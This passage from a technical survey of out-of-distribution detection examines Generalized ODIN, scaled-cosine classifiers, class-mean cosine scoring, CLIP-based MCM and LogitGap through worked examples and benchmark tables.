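The numerator is the joint probability that the image is ID and belongs to class y. The denominator is the probability that it is ID at all. Both should be small for an unfamiliar image. If they are 0.09 and 0.1, the quotient is 0.9, so two low numbers produce a confident prediction. The second row below is their example, and the other rows are invented:

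| Image | Joint probability, top class | Probability of being ID | Classifier's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat | 0.882 | 0.98 | 0.9 |
| Unfamiliar image | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Familiar image, halfway between cat and dog | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Another unfamiliar image | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The first two images get the same confidence, but they differ in both of the other columns. Hsu and colleagues prefer the joint probability as a detection score because its largest value also identifies the class.

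The division explains how a classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar image, but the last row shows that it doesn't explain why this happens so often.

A network could learn these probabilities directly from examples of OOD images, but Hsu and colleagues concede that there is no principled way to learn them without such examples. They therefore build the division into the network as prior knowledge and rely on ordinary training to give the two parts suitable values.

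### The two branches

The logit for class i is

fᵢ = hᵢ / g

Both branches start from the feature vector z. The divisor is

g = σ(BN(w_g·z + b_g))

A linear layer with weights w_g and bias b_g first reduces z to one number. Batch normalization (BN) then shifts and rescales that number using statistics from the training images. Hsu and colleagues include BN only to speed up training. Finally, the sigmoid, σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)), maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

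They tried three forms of h. The variant names begin with DeConf, for "decomposed confidence":

| Variant | Class score hᵢ | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| DeConf-I, inner product | wᵢ·z + bᵢ | Any number |
| DeConf-E, Euclidean distance | −‖z − wᵢ‖² | Zero or below |
| DeConf-C, cosine | wᵢ·z / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖z‖) | −1 to 1 |

If h is an inner product and g is fixed at 1, the model is an ordinary classifier. Since g is positive and the same for every class, the class with the largest h also has the largest logit. The detection score is normally the largest h, although g can also be used.

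The extra branch, g, adds little to a network's size or running time. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2024) uses the same g in its own detector. On a small ResNet, g added 64 parameters to about 276,000 and increased the running time by roughly 1%.

### One image through training and scoring

The invented cat-dog classifier with weight vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) can also use the cosine form of h. An image with feature vector (3, 1) then has a cosine of 0.949 with the cat vector and 0.316 with the dog vector. If g is 0.2, the logits are 4.74 and 1.58, and softmax gives cat a probability of 95.9%.

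Training minimizes the usual loss, −log p for the correct class. Each update changes both branches and all the earlier layers together. Varying g alone shows what it does to the loss:

| g | Logits | Probability of cat | Loss if the label is cat | Loss if the label is dog | Largest h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.49, 3.16 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 6.33 | 0.949 |
| 0.2 | 4.74, 1.58 | 95.9% | 0.041 | 3.20 | 0.949 |
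| 0.4 | 2.37, 0.79 | 82.9% | 0.187 | 1.77 | 0.949 |

If the label is cat, shrinking g reduces the loss. If the label is dog, the network has made a mistake, and shrinking g makes the mistake more costly. The slope of the loss with respect to g is

(h_y − Σⱼ pⱼhⱼ) / g²

where y is the correct class and pⱼ are the predicted probabilities. Training therefore pushes g down when the correct class scores above the weighted average and up when it scores below. At g = 0.2, the upward push from the label "dog" is about 24 times as strong as the downward push from "cat".

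At test time, the detector compares the largest h, here 0.949, with its threshold. If it uses input perturbation, it first moves the pixels in the direction that raises the largest h. Either way, g affects the decision only through training, where it shaped the features and weights that produce h.

### Where the network departs from the argument

The quotient is itself a probability in the probability formula, but in the network it is a logit that softmax converts to a probability. For example, if h = 0.09 and g = 0.1, the logit is 0.9, and the resulting confidence also depends on the other logits.

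A faithful version would use logarithms, because softmax exponentiates its inputs. Its logits would be

log p(y, d_in | x) − log p(d_in | x)

The second term is the same for every class, and subtracting the same amount from every logit doesn't change the softmax output. The network's output would not depend on its estimate of p(d_in | x), so training could not improve that estimate. Dividing by g avoids this problem because a smaller g widens the gaps between logits. But the probability formula then no longer determines what g should be. The class scores can't be probabilities either, since cosines can be negative and a negative squared distance is never positive.

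Training also leaves the scale of the two parts open. Multiplying h and g by the same positive number c changes neither the logits nor the loss:

(c × hᵢ) / (c × g) = hᵢ / g

If c is the same for all images, this does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. The trouble is that c can differ between images, as for these two invented pictures of cats:

| Image | h for cat and dog | g | Logits | Detection score |
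|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 8 and 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.4 and 0.05 | 0.05 | 8 and 1 | 0.4 |

The loss is the same for both images. Swapping their values of h and g would leave the loss unchanged but reverse the detector's ranking of the images.

The sigmoid keeps g below 1, which limits this freedom on one side, but g can still come arbitrarily close to zero. The inner-product form adds no limit. Doubling the length of z doubles all the class scores, apart from the biases, so the length can supply a different c for each image.

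The cosine form is stricter because no class score can exceed 1 and rescaling z or the weight vectors has no effect. In general, all the cosines can approach zero together only if z becomes nearly orthogonal to every class's weight vector, which is at least a plausible sign of an unfamiliar image. The network can still offset a change in z's direction with a change in g, so some ambiguity remains.

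Hsu and colleagues admit that their structure "does not necessarily guarantee the decomposed confidence effect to happen", but they give an informal reason to expect it. Images far from the bulk of the training data tend to have low class scores, so training must shrink g to make their logits large enough. Typical images reach high class scores easily, so training has less need to shrink g. As a result, g should be smaller for unusual images, as the probability of being ID would be.

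The slope formula partly supports this. A correctly classified image with cosines of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, needs a g of about 0.03 to reach the confidence that the earlier cat image reaches with a g of 0.2. For misclassified images, however, training can push g in the opposite direction. The explanation also assumes that what g learns from unusual training images carries over to OOD images, which the network never sees in training.

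### Results on CIFAR

The main experiments used DenseNets and no OOD images for tuning. ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector and DeConf-C all used the ID-only rule for ε, and the Mahalanobis detector gave every layer equal weight. These are the AUROC figures for CIFAR-100, averaged over three training runs:

| OOD set | Softmax score | ODIN | Mahalanobis | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 79.0% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 97.6% |
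| TinyImageNet, resized | 76.4% | 91.1% | 96.4% | 98.6% |
| LSUN, cropped | 78.6% | 89.9% | 81.2% | 95.3% |
| LSUN, resized | 78.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% | 98.7% |
| iSUN | 76.8% | 91.6% | 96.5% | 98.4% |
| SVHN | 78.1% | 85.6% | 89.9% | 95.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 48.0% | 62.0% | 100% | 99.9% |

The differences are larger at the strict threshold. On resized TinyImageNet, DeConf-C rejected 93.3% of the OOD images, against 82.0% for Mahalanobis, the next best. On SVHN, it rejected 77.0%, against 43.3%. When it was trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was at least 98.3% on every OOD set.

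DeConf-C also beat most of the published results for detectors tuned on the OOD set, although those results came from separately trained networks. The exception was the tuned Mahalanobis detector on SVHN with CIFAR-100, which reached 97.2%.

The highest figures come from the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet images, which are among the weakest test images. *CSI* (2020), a paper on novelty detection, reports that broken image operations left artificial noise in them. A score that measured only an image's smoothness detected them surprisingly well but failed on corrected versions. Zhang and colleagues leave both sets out of their benchmark for this reason. The SVHN result does not have this problem, and DeConf-C still leads there by six points.

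DeConf-C's lead over Mahalanobis also depends on the network. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC on resized TinyImageNet was 95.9%, slightly below Mahalanobis at 96.3%. It rejected 76.5% of those images, 17 points fewer than with the other network, and 55.1% of SVHN images, 22 points fewer. These drops are hard to reconcile with Hsu and colleagues' description of DeConf-C as insensitive to the type and depth of the network.

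### Testing h and g separately

To see what each part contributes, Hsu and colleagues trained ResNet-34 networks with and without g, and left out input perturbation. The table shows their AUROC averaged over the OOD sets that contain real images. The last column shows results with dropout added just before the h and g branches, where 70% of the features are randomly set to zero at each training step.

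| Form of h and score used | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product, g fixed at 1 | 91.7% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 75.1% |
| Inner product, score h | 98.4% | 98.0% | 82.6% | 85.3% |
| Inner product, score g | 98.1% | 97.1% | 63.2% | 80.5% |
| Distance, g fixed at 1 | 92.5% | 92.6% | 74.3% | 76.0% |
| Distance, score h | 95.6% | 97.7% | 93.5% | 85.9% |
| Distance, score g | 96.6% | 96.9% | 56.7% | 81.9% |
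| Cosine, g fixed at 1 | 60.8% | 75.1% | 62.2% | 67.1% |
| Cosine, score h | 93.1% | 97.3% | 92.5% | 86.8% |
| Cosine, score g | 90.6% | 88.2% | 46.2% | 80.1% |

Training with g helped h in every case, most clearly in the inner-product results on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The figures without g match the softmax baseline exactly, so the comparison also involves a switch from softmax probabilities to raw class scores. That switch probably explains little of the gain on CIFAR-10, where Hendrycks and colleagues gained only 0.14 points by using the maximum logit.

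The cosine comparison exaggerates the benefit of the decomposition. Without g, cosines between −1 and 1 go straight into softmax, so with 100 classes the correct class can get a probability of at most 7%. The network can't fit its training labels confidently without some scaling, so the 30-point gain on CIFAR-100 doesn't show that g estimates the probability of being ID.

On CIFAR-100 without dropout, g mostly failed to detect OOD images. In the cosine network, its average AUROC was 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing, while h reached 92.5%. If g had behaved like p(d_in | x), it should have detected these images. DeConf-C's good results on this dataset therefore don't depend on the decomposition that motivated it.

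DeConf-I also performed poorly. On resized TinyImageNet, its h reached 76.6%, barely above the softmax score's 75.1%. On Gaussian noise, it reached only 31.9%, meaning that noise usually scored as more in-distribution than real CIFAR-100 images. With a DenseNet and input perturbation, the result on noise was 6.8%.

Hsu and colleagues suspect overfitting, and dropout did raise g to about 80% in all three networks. But it lowered h by about eight points in the distance form and six in the cosine form, which they suggest is because masking features distorts the comparison between an image and the class centers. No setting made both h and g work well on CIFAR-100, and they leave the search for a better pair to future work.

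Generalized ODIN uses DeConf-C for the main comparison because it was the most robust variant in these tests. The tests used the same OOD sets, so the choice of variant depended on OOD results, even though the choice of ε did not. The variant made a considerable difference on resized TinyImageNet with a CIFAR-100 DenseNet, where the three reached 81.2%, 97.4% and 98.6%.

Input perturbation contributed less than g did. With the CIFAR-100 ResNet-34, it raised the cosine score's AUROC from 91.8% to 95.9% on resized TinyImageNet but lowered it slightly on SVHN, from 93.6% to 93.2%. LeVine and colleagues found that perturbation harmed their own detector.

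### The cost in accuracy

Adding g makes the classifier slightly worse at its main job, mostly on CIFAR-100:

| Training set and network | Ordinary classifier | DeConf-I | DeConf-E | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 78.5% | 76.0% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 with dropout | 78.2% | 77.4% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-28-10 | 80.8% | 78.3% | 78.4% | 78.4% |

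Hsu and colleagues suggest that the network can reduce its training loss by shrinking g instead of raising h for the correct class. Dropout limits the fall in accuracy to about one point, but it also removes much of the improvement in detection for the cosine and distance forms.

### Later tests on harder OOD sets

Zhang and colleagues retested Generalized ODIN on their benchmark, with a ResNet-50 for the full ImageNet and a ResNet-18 elsewhere. These are AUROC figures:

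| Training set and OOD group | Softmax score | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 88.0% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 90.7% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 77.8% | 85.7% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, near-OOD | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, far-OOD | 90.1% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet, near-OOD | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| ImageNet, far-OOD | 85.2% | 85.5% |

The improvement on far-OOD images largely holds up on CIFAR but nearly vanishes on the full ImageNet. On near-OOD images, Generalized ODIN did five or six points worse than the softmax score with both versions of ImageNet. Classification accuracy also fell, for example from 77.3% to 74.5% on CIFAR-100. The full ImageNet result may somewhat understate the method's performance. When no official network was available, Zhang and colleagues adapted an ordinary trained one for 30 epochs, which may train h and g less effectively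 than starting from scratch.

All four members of the original team contributed to a follow-up study, *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which tested the cosine form on a Wide ResNet without input perturbation. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the cosine form reached an AUROC of 95.4% on SVHN, compared with 77.4% for the softmax score. On CIFAR-10, whose images are much closer in style to the training images, it did worse than the softmax score, with 76.9% against 80.7%. But when the network was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, the cosine form did better, with 92.3% against 88.9%, so similarity in style alone doesn't determine which score works better.

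### How far g is a temperature

The function g acts as an input-dependent temperature. It is applied during training and is always below 1, so it sharpens the probabilities, whereas ODIN uses a high T after training to flatten them. DeConf then scores images by h alone, while ODIN keeps the temperature in its score.

Hsu and colleagues think g is more than a scale mainly because g alone often detects OOD images better than the softmax score does. They propose that g may reflect how strongly the classifier assumes that every image belongs to a known class.

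The evidence shows that g can contain information about familiarity, but so can an input-dependent temperature, as shown by two results that do not depend on the probability argument. *Temperature as Uncertainty in Contrastive Learning* (2021) uses such a temperature for OOD detection in networks trained without labels. Techapanurak and colleagues, who developed a similar cosine network in 2019, found that just multiplying ordinary logits by a learned, input-dependent scale raised AUROC on resized TinyImageNet from 76.6% to 88.7%.

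A simpler explanation is that g produces some of the overconfidence that training encourages. Tian and colleagues still interpret the divisor as the probability of being ID, but they also say that it learns to push the probability of the correct class toward 1 and continues to do so at test time. If g supplies part of that increase, h can stay moderate, and scoring by h leaves out the inflated part. This would explain why h can work well even when g doesn't.

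LeVine and colleagues go further and use g in the opposite direction. Their detector, AbeT, computes the energy score from the divided logits:

log Σᵢ exp(hᵢ / g)

Under the original interpretation, g should be small for OOD images, so dividing by it would make their logits larger and their scores higher, when they should be lower. AbeT works only if g tends to be large for OOD images, or if h separates them strongly enough to compensate. AbeT reached an average AUROC of 94.0% on CIFAR-100, against 90.7% for Generalized ODIN in the same comparison.

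The usual energy formula also multiplies the logarithm by the temperature. Restoring that factor in AbeT lowered its AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 82.1%, which suggests that g was larger for OOD images on that network.

LeVine and colleagues attribute this to mistakes during training. The network learns to raise g when its prediction is likely to be wrong, and treats OOD images like the ID images it misclassifies. Generalized ODIN also separates these two groups poorly. On CIFAR-10, its FPR95 was 15.6% with correctly classified ID images and 42.7% with misclassified ones. This pattern alone doesn't establish what g represents, because a joint probability would also be low for ambiguous ID images.

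A test on MNIST fits their account better. After three epochs, when the network classified 88.3% of the training digits correctly, AbeT separated digits from textures with an AUROC of 95.5%. After eight epochs, training accuracy was 98.2% and AUROC had fallen to 7.9%, so textures nearly always scored as more familiar than digits. By then the network made few mistakes that would push g up, so the downward push that Hsu and colleagues describe may have outweighed them. This is a guess, because h also changes between epochs and the test covers only one pair of datasets.

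Neither account explains why dropout made g a much better sign of familiarity on the CIFAR-100 ResNets. Dropout makes mistakes more common during training, so by the reasoning behind AbeT, it should have raised g for unfamiliar images and made g a worse sign of familiarity.

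## Scoring by cosine similarity

Techapanurak and colleagues designed almost the same network as the cosine form of Generalized ODIN, but without the probability argument. They adapted it from metric learning, where researchers train networks to place images of the same thing close together, for example to check whether two photographs show the same face. Their detector recognized unfamiliar images far better than the softmax score did, but their tests suggest that the cosine accounts for only part of the improvement.

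### The scaled-cosine classifier

The method replaces a network's final layer and leaves the rest alone. The logit for class i is

fᵢ = s × cos θᵢ

where θᵢ is the angle between the feature vector z and the class's weight vector wᵢ. The network computes the scale s from the same features:

s = exp(BN(w_s·z + b_s))

As in Generalized ODIN, a linear layer and batch normalization (BN) turn z into one number, and s is the exponential of that number, which makes it positive. Training uses the usual loss and only ID images. At test time, the detection score is the largest cosine, without s. The length of z doesn't affect the cosine, but it can affect s and therefore training.

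Softmax needs the scale because cosines are never more than 2 apart. Suppose the correct class has a cosine of 0.8 and every other class has 0.1. The correct class then gets these probabilities:

| Scale s | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 78.6% | 25.1% |
| 10 | 99.2% | 91.7% |
| 16 | above 99.9% | 99.9% |

With 100 classes, raising the scale s from 1 to 16 reduces the loss from 3.9 to about 0.001. A classifier with more classes needs a larger scale to reach the same confidence.

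### Multiplying by an exponential or dividing by a sigmoid

Hsu and colleagues divide the cosine by a sigmoid, σ(a), which is the same as multiplying it by 1 + exp(−a). The two networks then compare as follows:

| | Scaled cosine | Generalized ODIN, cosine form |
|---|---|---|
| Class score | Cosine | Cosine |
| Learned number a | BN(w·z + b) | BN(w·z + b) |
| Logit | exp(a) × cosine | (1 + exp(−a)) × cosine |
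| Range of the scale | Above 0 | Above 1 |
| Weight decay on the class vectors | None | None |
| Detection score | Largest cosine | Largest cosine |
| Input perturbation | None | Small step, with ε chosen on ID images |

The opposite signs of a make no real difference, because the network learns the weights that produce a and can reverse their signs. Otherwise, the scales differ only by the added 1. For example, a = 3 gives a scale of 20.1 in the first network, and a = −3 gives 21.1 in the second.

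The results are also close. With DenseNets trained on CIFAR-100, the scaled cosine had an AUROC of 97.8% on resized TinyImageNet and 96.9% on SVHN, compared with 98.6% and 95.9% for Generalized ODIN with input perturbation. The two teams trained their networks separately, so differences this small are weak evidence that either method is better.

### Separating the cosine from the scale

Techapanurak and colleagues tested the parts of their design on a Wide ResNet-28-10, with resized TinyImageNet as the OOD set. These are the AUROC figures:

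| Logits | Scale | Weight decay on final layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (softmax baseline) | None | Yes | 89.2% | 76.6% |
| Ordinary | Predicted | Yes | 95.7% | 88.7% |
| Cosine | 16 | Yes | 94.1% | 82.8% |
| Cosine | 32 | Yes | 96.5% | 89.0% |
| Cosine | 64 | Yes | 87.1% | 95.7% |
| Cosine | 128 | Yes | 62.0% | 94.8% |
| Cosine | Predicted | Yes | 95.2% | 91.3% |
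| Cosine | Predicted | No | 97.7% | 95.8% |

On CIFAR-100, the full method gained 19 points over the baseline. Adding a predicted scale to ordinary logits, which still depend on the length of z, added 12 of those points. Switching to cosines then added fewer than three, and removing weight decay added the rest. On CIFAR-10, the switch to cosines by itself slightly lowered the AUROC.

Direction alone therefore doesn't explain the gain. All the cosine networks in the table score images by direction, yet their AUROC on CIFAR-10 ranges from 62.0% to 97.7%, depending on their training. Hsu and colleagues' poor results with unscaled cosines fit this pattern, because the scale, like the divisor g, affects detection only through training.

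However, the scale doesn't have to vary between images. On CIFAR-100, a fixed scale of 64 did almost as well as the full method, and over four points better than a predicted scale trained with the same weight decay. The advantage of predicting the scale is that it avoids a search for the best fixed value, which was 64 on CIFAR-100 but 32 on CIFAR-10, where 64 did poorly.

Weight decay may matter because it shrinks the class vectors. The length of wᵢ has no effect on a cosine, but the gradient of the cosine with respect to wᵢ is proportional to 1/‖wᵢ‖. Halving the vector's length doubles the gradient, so each step of plain gradient descent turns the vector about four times as far. Weight decay could therefore keep the class directions from settling. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

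Metric-learning networks usually insert an extra layer before computing the cosine similarity. The features entering the final layer of a modern network are usually non-negative, so they occupy only a small part of the space, and an extra layer lets them point in any direction. The extra layer made detection worse here, with a best AUROC of 87.6% on CIFAR-100.

The paper's title calls the method "hyperparameter-free", which is accurate for someone using the finished detector. But its designers chose the exponential, the single layer and no weight decay because these worked best in experiments, and the ablation measured success on a single set of OOD images. That set is a narrow basis for those choices, especially because its images are shrunken photographs.

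### Results, accuracy and running time

Because the detector has no settings, its score on an OOD set is the same whether or not the experimenter has seen that set. The table compares its AUROC with that of the Mahalanobis detector, which is sensitive to tuning. The training set is CIFAR-100, and the OOD sets include STL-10, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles:

| Network and OOD set | Scaled cosine | Mahalanobis, tuned on the same set | Mahalanobis, tuned on other sets |
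|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, TinyImageNet resized | 97.8% | 96.8% | 75.3% |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 96.9% | 96.5% | 68.9% |
| DenseNet, Food-101 | 90.8% | 67.1% | 62.7% |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 90.3% | 91.6% | 70.2% |
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet resized | 95.8% | 97.8% | 88.3% |
| Wide ResNet, SVHN | 97.5% | 98.0% | 86.7% |
| Wide ResNet, Food-101 | 92.5% | 91.2% | 80.5% |
| Wide ResNet, STL-10 | 88.9% | 94.7% | 84.2% |

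The cosine score outperforms the Mahalanobis detector in every comparison where the detector isn't tuned on the test set. With that tuning, the two perform similarly on most datasets, and the Mahalanobis detector does better on STL-10.

With the DenseNet, the cosine score and ODIN tuned on Food-101 both reached an AUROC of 90.8% on that dataset. But the accuracy figures that Techapanurak and colleagues report at the 95% threshold imply that the cosine detector did worse there, accepting about 58% of the food photographs while ODIN accepted about 35%.

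The new final layer slightly reduces classification accuracy:

| Network and training set | Ordinary final layer | Scaled cosine |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 94.9% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.0% | 75.7% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 81.0% | 78.5% |

Techapanurak and colleagues suggest that anyone who needs the lost accuracy can classify with an ordinary network and use the cosine network only for detection. This requires training and running two networks.

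The detector is fast because it needs only one pass through the network. On a batch of 128 images, the DenseNet took 0.08 seconds with the cosine score, 0.19 with ODIN and 0.67 with the Mahalanobis detector. The Wide ResNet took 0.22, 0.61 and 1.61 seconds. Noh et al. (2023), in *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-Based SoftMax Loss*, report a similar threefold speed advantage over methods that process the input. They also train with cosines, but their score combines the feature norm with the Mahalanobis distance.

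In 2019, Techapanurak and colleagues wrote that "an open question is why this method works so well". As further evidence that it works, they drew two-dimensional maps of the feature vectors. In the ordinary network, each class was tightly packed, but many OOD images landed among the classes. In the cosine network, the classes were more spread out and overlapped less with OOD images. Such maps distort distances, so they illustrate the result but don't explain it. The published version, *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Cosine Similarity* (2020), adds "an intuitive explanation", according to its abstract, of why cosine similarity works better than softmax probabilities and logits.

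### Class means in place of class weights

A cosine score can also work on an ordinary network without retraining. Nguyen and colleagues call their post-hoc method Class Typical Matching (CTM). It averages the training feature vectors of each class k to get a mean μₖ, and then scores an image by

S(x) = maxₖ cos(μₖ, z)

The obvious alternative is to keep the class weight vectors, but these don't necessarily point toward typical images. A classifier's weights only have to separate the classes. Suppose the mean features are (3, 2) for cats and (2, 3) for dogs. The weights (1, −1) for cat and (−1, 1) for dog separate them perfectly. An unfamiliar image has the features (3, 0):

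| Image | Features | Cosine with the cat weights | Cosine with the cat mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | (3, 2) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Unfamiliar image | (3, 0) | 0.71 | 0.83 |

Compared with the weights, the unfamiliar image looks more like a cat than the typical cat does. Using the mean reverses the order.

Nguyen and colleagues tested both kinds of cosine on the same trained networks. These are average AUROC figures over six OOD sets:

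| Network and training set | Unmodified network | Cosine with weights | Cosine with means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-40-2, CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Wide ResNet-40-2, CIFAR-100 | 77.4% | 79.8% | 87.0% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 94.4% | 96.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 75.0% | 89.1% |

Removing length from the score helped one network slightly and hurt the other, by five points on CIFAR-100. The large gains came from using the means instead of the weights as the reference direction. Classifying by the nearest mean would reduce the DenseNet's CIFAR-100 accuracy from 75.1% to 71.7%, but a detector can avoid this by keeping the original classifier's predictions.

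On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, CTM had an average FPR95 of 38.9%, compared with 54.3% for the nearest-neighbor method, the next best, and 67.0% for the softmax score. On CIFAR, the nearest-neighbor method was about as good as CTM, with an AUROC of 96.7% against CTM's 96.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.6% against 89.1% on CIFAR-100.

The averages conceal large differences between OOD sets. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, CTM reduced FPR95 from 84.8% to 20.4% on textures and from 81.7% to 10.0% on SVHN, compared with the softmax score. But on the scenes in Places365 it raised FPR95 from 82.6% to 88.4%. The same weakness appears with MobileNetV2, a small network trained on ImageNet:

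| OOD set | Softmax score | ODIN | Energy score | CTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 85.3% | 87.6% | 88.9% | 90.4% |
| SUN | 77.1% | 85.9% | 84.5% | 77.6% |
| Places | 76.3% | 84.7% | 81.2% | 73.0% |
| Textures | 77.3% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 96.6% |
| Average AUROC | 79.0% | 85.8% | 84.9% | 84.4% |

CTM, which scores an input by its cosine to the class mean, is not uniformly better than the softmax score. It was no better overall on the two scene collections, and its average depends heavily on its results on textures.

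### The influence argument

Nguyen and colleagues justify the cosine as a measure of how strongly two images are linked through the final layer's weights. A small change in the weights that makes the network less certain about a typical cat should also make it less certain about other cats, but have less effect on an unfamiliar image. They measure this link by the cosine between two gradients, one for each image. GradNorm uses the size of these gradients as its score, while the cosine depends only on their direction.

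For a class mean μₖ that the network assigns to class k with near certainty, the measure works out to

K(μₖ, z) = cos(μₖ, z) × (pₖ − 1/N) / √[(1 − 1/N)(‖p‖² − 1/N)]

where p is the list of probabilities for the test image and N is the number of classes. The published formula lacks the square root, but this doesn't affect the argument.

When the network is certain about the test image, the fraction equals 1 and the measure is the cosine. If the network divides its probability evenly between two of many classes, the fraction falls to about 0.7. The full measure therefore also depends on the network's confidence, which CTM leaves out. The derivation shows that the cosine is a natural measure of similarity for a classifier, but it assumes that unfamiliar images have little influence on typical ones. A detector needs this assumption to hold, and only experiments can establish that it does.

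### Cosines between images and text

In a vision-language model, the reference direction can come from text. CLIP, an early example, has one encoder for images and another for text. Its training on 400 million pairs of images and descriptions raised the cosine between each image's embedding (its feature vector) and that of its description. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a sentence for each class, such as "this is a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose sentence has the largest cosine with the image.

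Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, use these cosines for a detector called Maximum Concept Matching (MCM). If cᵢ is the cosine between the image and the text for class i, the score is

S(x) = maxᵢ exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ is normally 1. The detector needs a list of class names but no training images. An image is OOD if its class isn't on the list, even if CLIP saw many images of that class during training.

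Ming and colleagues observed that an unfamiliar image has similar cosines with all the class texts, while a familiar image has one that stands out. The largest cosine alone can miss this difference, because it is often similar for familiar and unfamiliar images. They argue that softmax makes the difference clearer, but they expect it to hurt detection with an ordinary classifier, because training has already pushed the logits far apart.

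An invented example with 100 classes shows the effect. For simplicity, all 99 losing classes have the same cosine:

| Image | Largest cosine | Other cosines | Largest minus the others | MCM, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.01126 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.01082 |

The unfamiliar image ranks higher by largest cosine but lower by MCM. At τ = 1, softmax leaves every probability close to 1/100, although Ming and colleagues describe it as sharpening the scores. Cosine differences are so small that τ = 1 already acts as a high temperature. As with ODIN, images are then ranked approximately by their largest value minus the mean. This also explains why raising τ to 10 hardly changed Ming and colleagues' results.

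They also prove that softmax can't increase the share of OOD images accepted if τ is large enough. The proof assumes that for every OOD image, the second-largest cosine exceeds the average of the losing cosines by less than a fixed amount δ. The condition on the temperature is

τ > λ(N − 1)(λ₀ + δ − c₂) / (Nλ − 1)

where λ is the threshold for MCM, λ₀ the threshold for the plain cosine, and c₂ the second-largest cosine. For a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Ming and colleagues estimate λ = 0.011, λ₀ = 0.26, δ = 0.03 and c₂ = 0.23, which gives a minimum of about 0.65. They conclude that τ = 1 is provably better than no softmax. The estimate is fragile, because the denominator is only 0.1. If λ were 0.0105, which also rounds to 0.011, the minimum would be 1.25.

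The measured benefit is clearer. These are FPR95 figures for CLIP, averaged over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and textures:

| Known classes | Largest cosine | MCM |
|---|---|---|
| Car models (Stanford-Cars) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pet breeds (Oxford-Pet) | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Dishes (Food-101) | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 13.9% | 2.6% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 69.1% | 42.7% |

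Softmax helped a lot on the full ImageNet but little on narrow tasks, where the plain cosine was already nearly perfect. Averaging the text embeddings of five different sentences per class also helped, reducing FPR95 on ImageNet from 38.2% to 35.2% with a larger CLIP model.

Text embeddings worked much better as reference points than averages of image features. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector with CLIP's image features had an AUROC of 73.1%, against 90.8% for MCM. However, MCM did worse than a linear classifier that Ming and colleagues trained on the larger model's image features. The classifier's energy score had an FPR95 of 29.4% and an AUROC of 93.5%, against 38.2% and 91.5% for MCM.

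### LogitGap's reply to MCM

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) objects that softmax discards the size of the logits, so that different patterns of logits can end up with similar probabilities. Its LogitGap score instead averages the gaps directly. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest, z′₁ to z′ₘ, the score is

S(x) = z′₁ − (z′₂ + … + z′ₘ) / (m − 1)

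Here m is the number of logits the score keeps. If it keeps the logits of all N classes, the score ranks images by the largest logit minus the mean, as softmax does at very high temperatures. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change LogitGap, so, like softmax, it doesn't preserve their absolute level.

The paper proves that LogitGap accepts no more OOD images than MCM when the temperature τ is above 2(N − 1), where N is the number of classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that threshold is 1,998, whereas MCM normally uses a temperature of 1. At temperatures that high, the two methods already rank images almost identically, so the theorem is of little use for comparing them in practice.

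The more important change is to keep only the largest logits. Classes unrelated to an image contribute mostly noise, and a classifier with 1,000 classes has many of them. The standard version keeps the top 20%. An adaptive version chooses how many to keep (m) using at most 100 ID images and artificial OOD features, made by mixing ID features and adding noise.

Choosing m has much the same effect as choosing a temperature. A small m, like a low temperature, emphasizes the gap between the largest and second-largest logits, while a large m uses the average gap. The earlier dog photograph, with logits 10, 8 and 0, scores 6 if m = 3 and 2 if m = 2. The unfamiliar image, with logits 5, 1 and 1, scores 4 in both cases.

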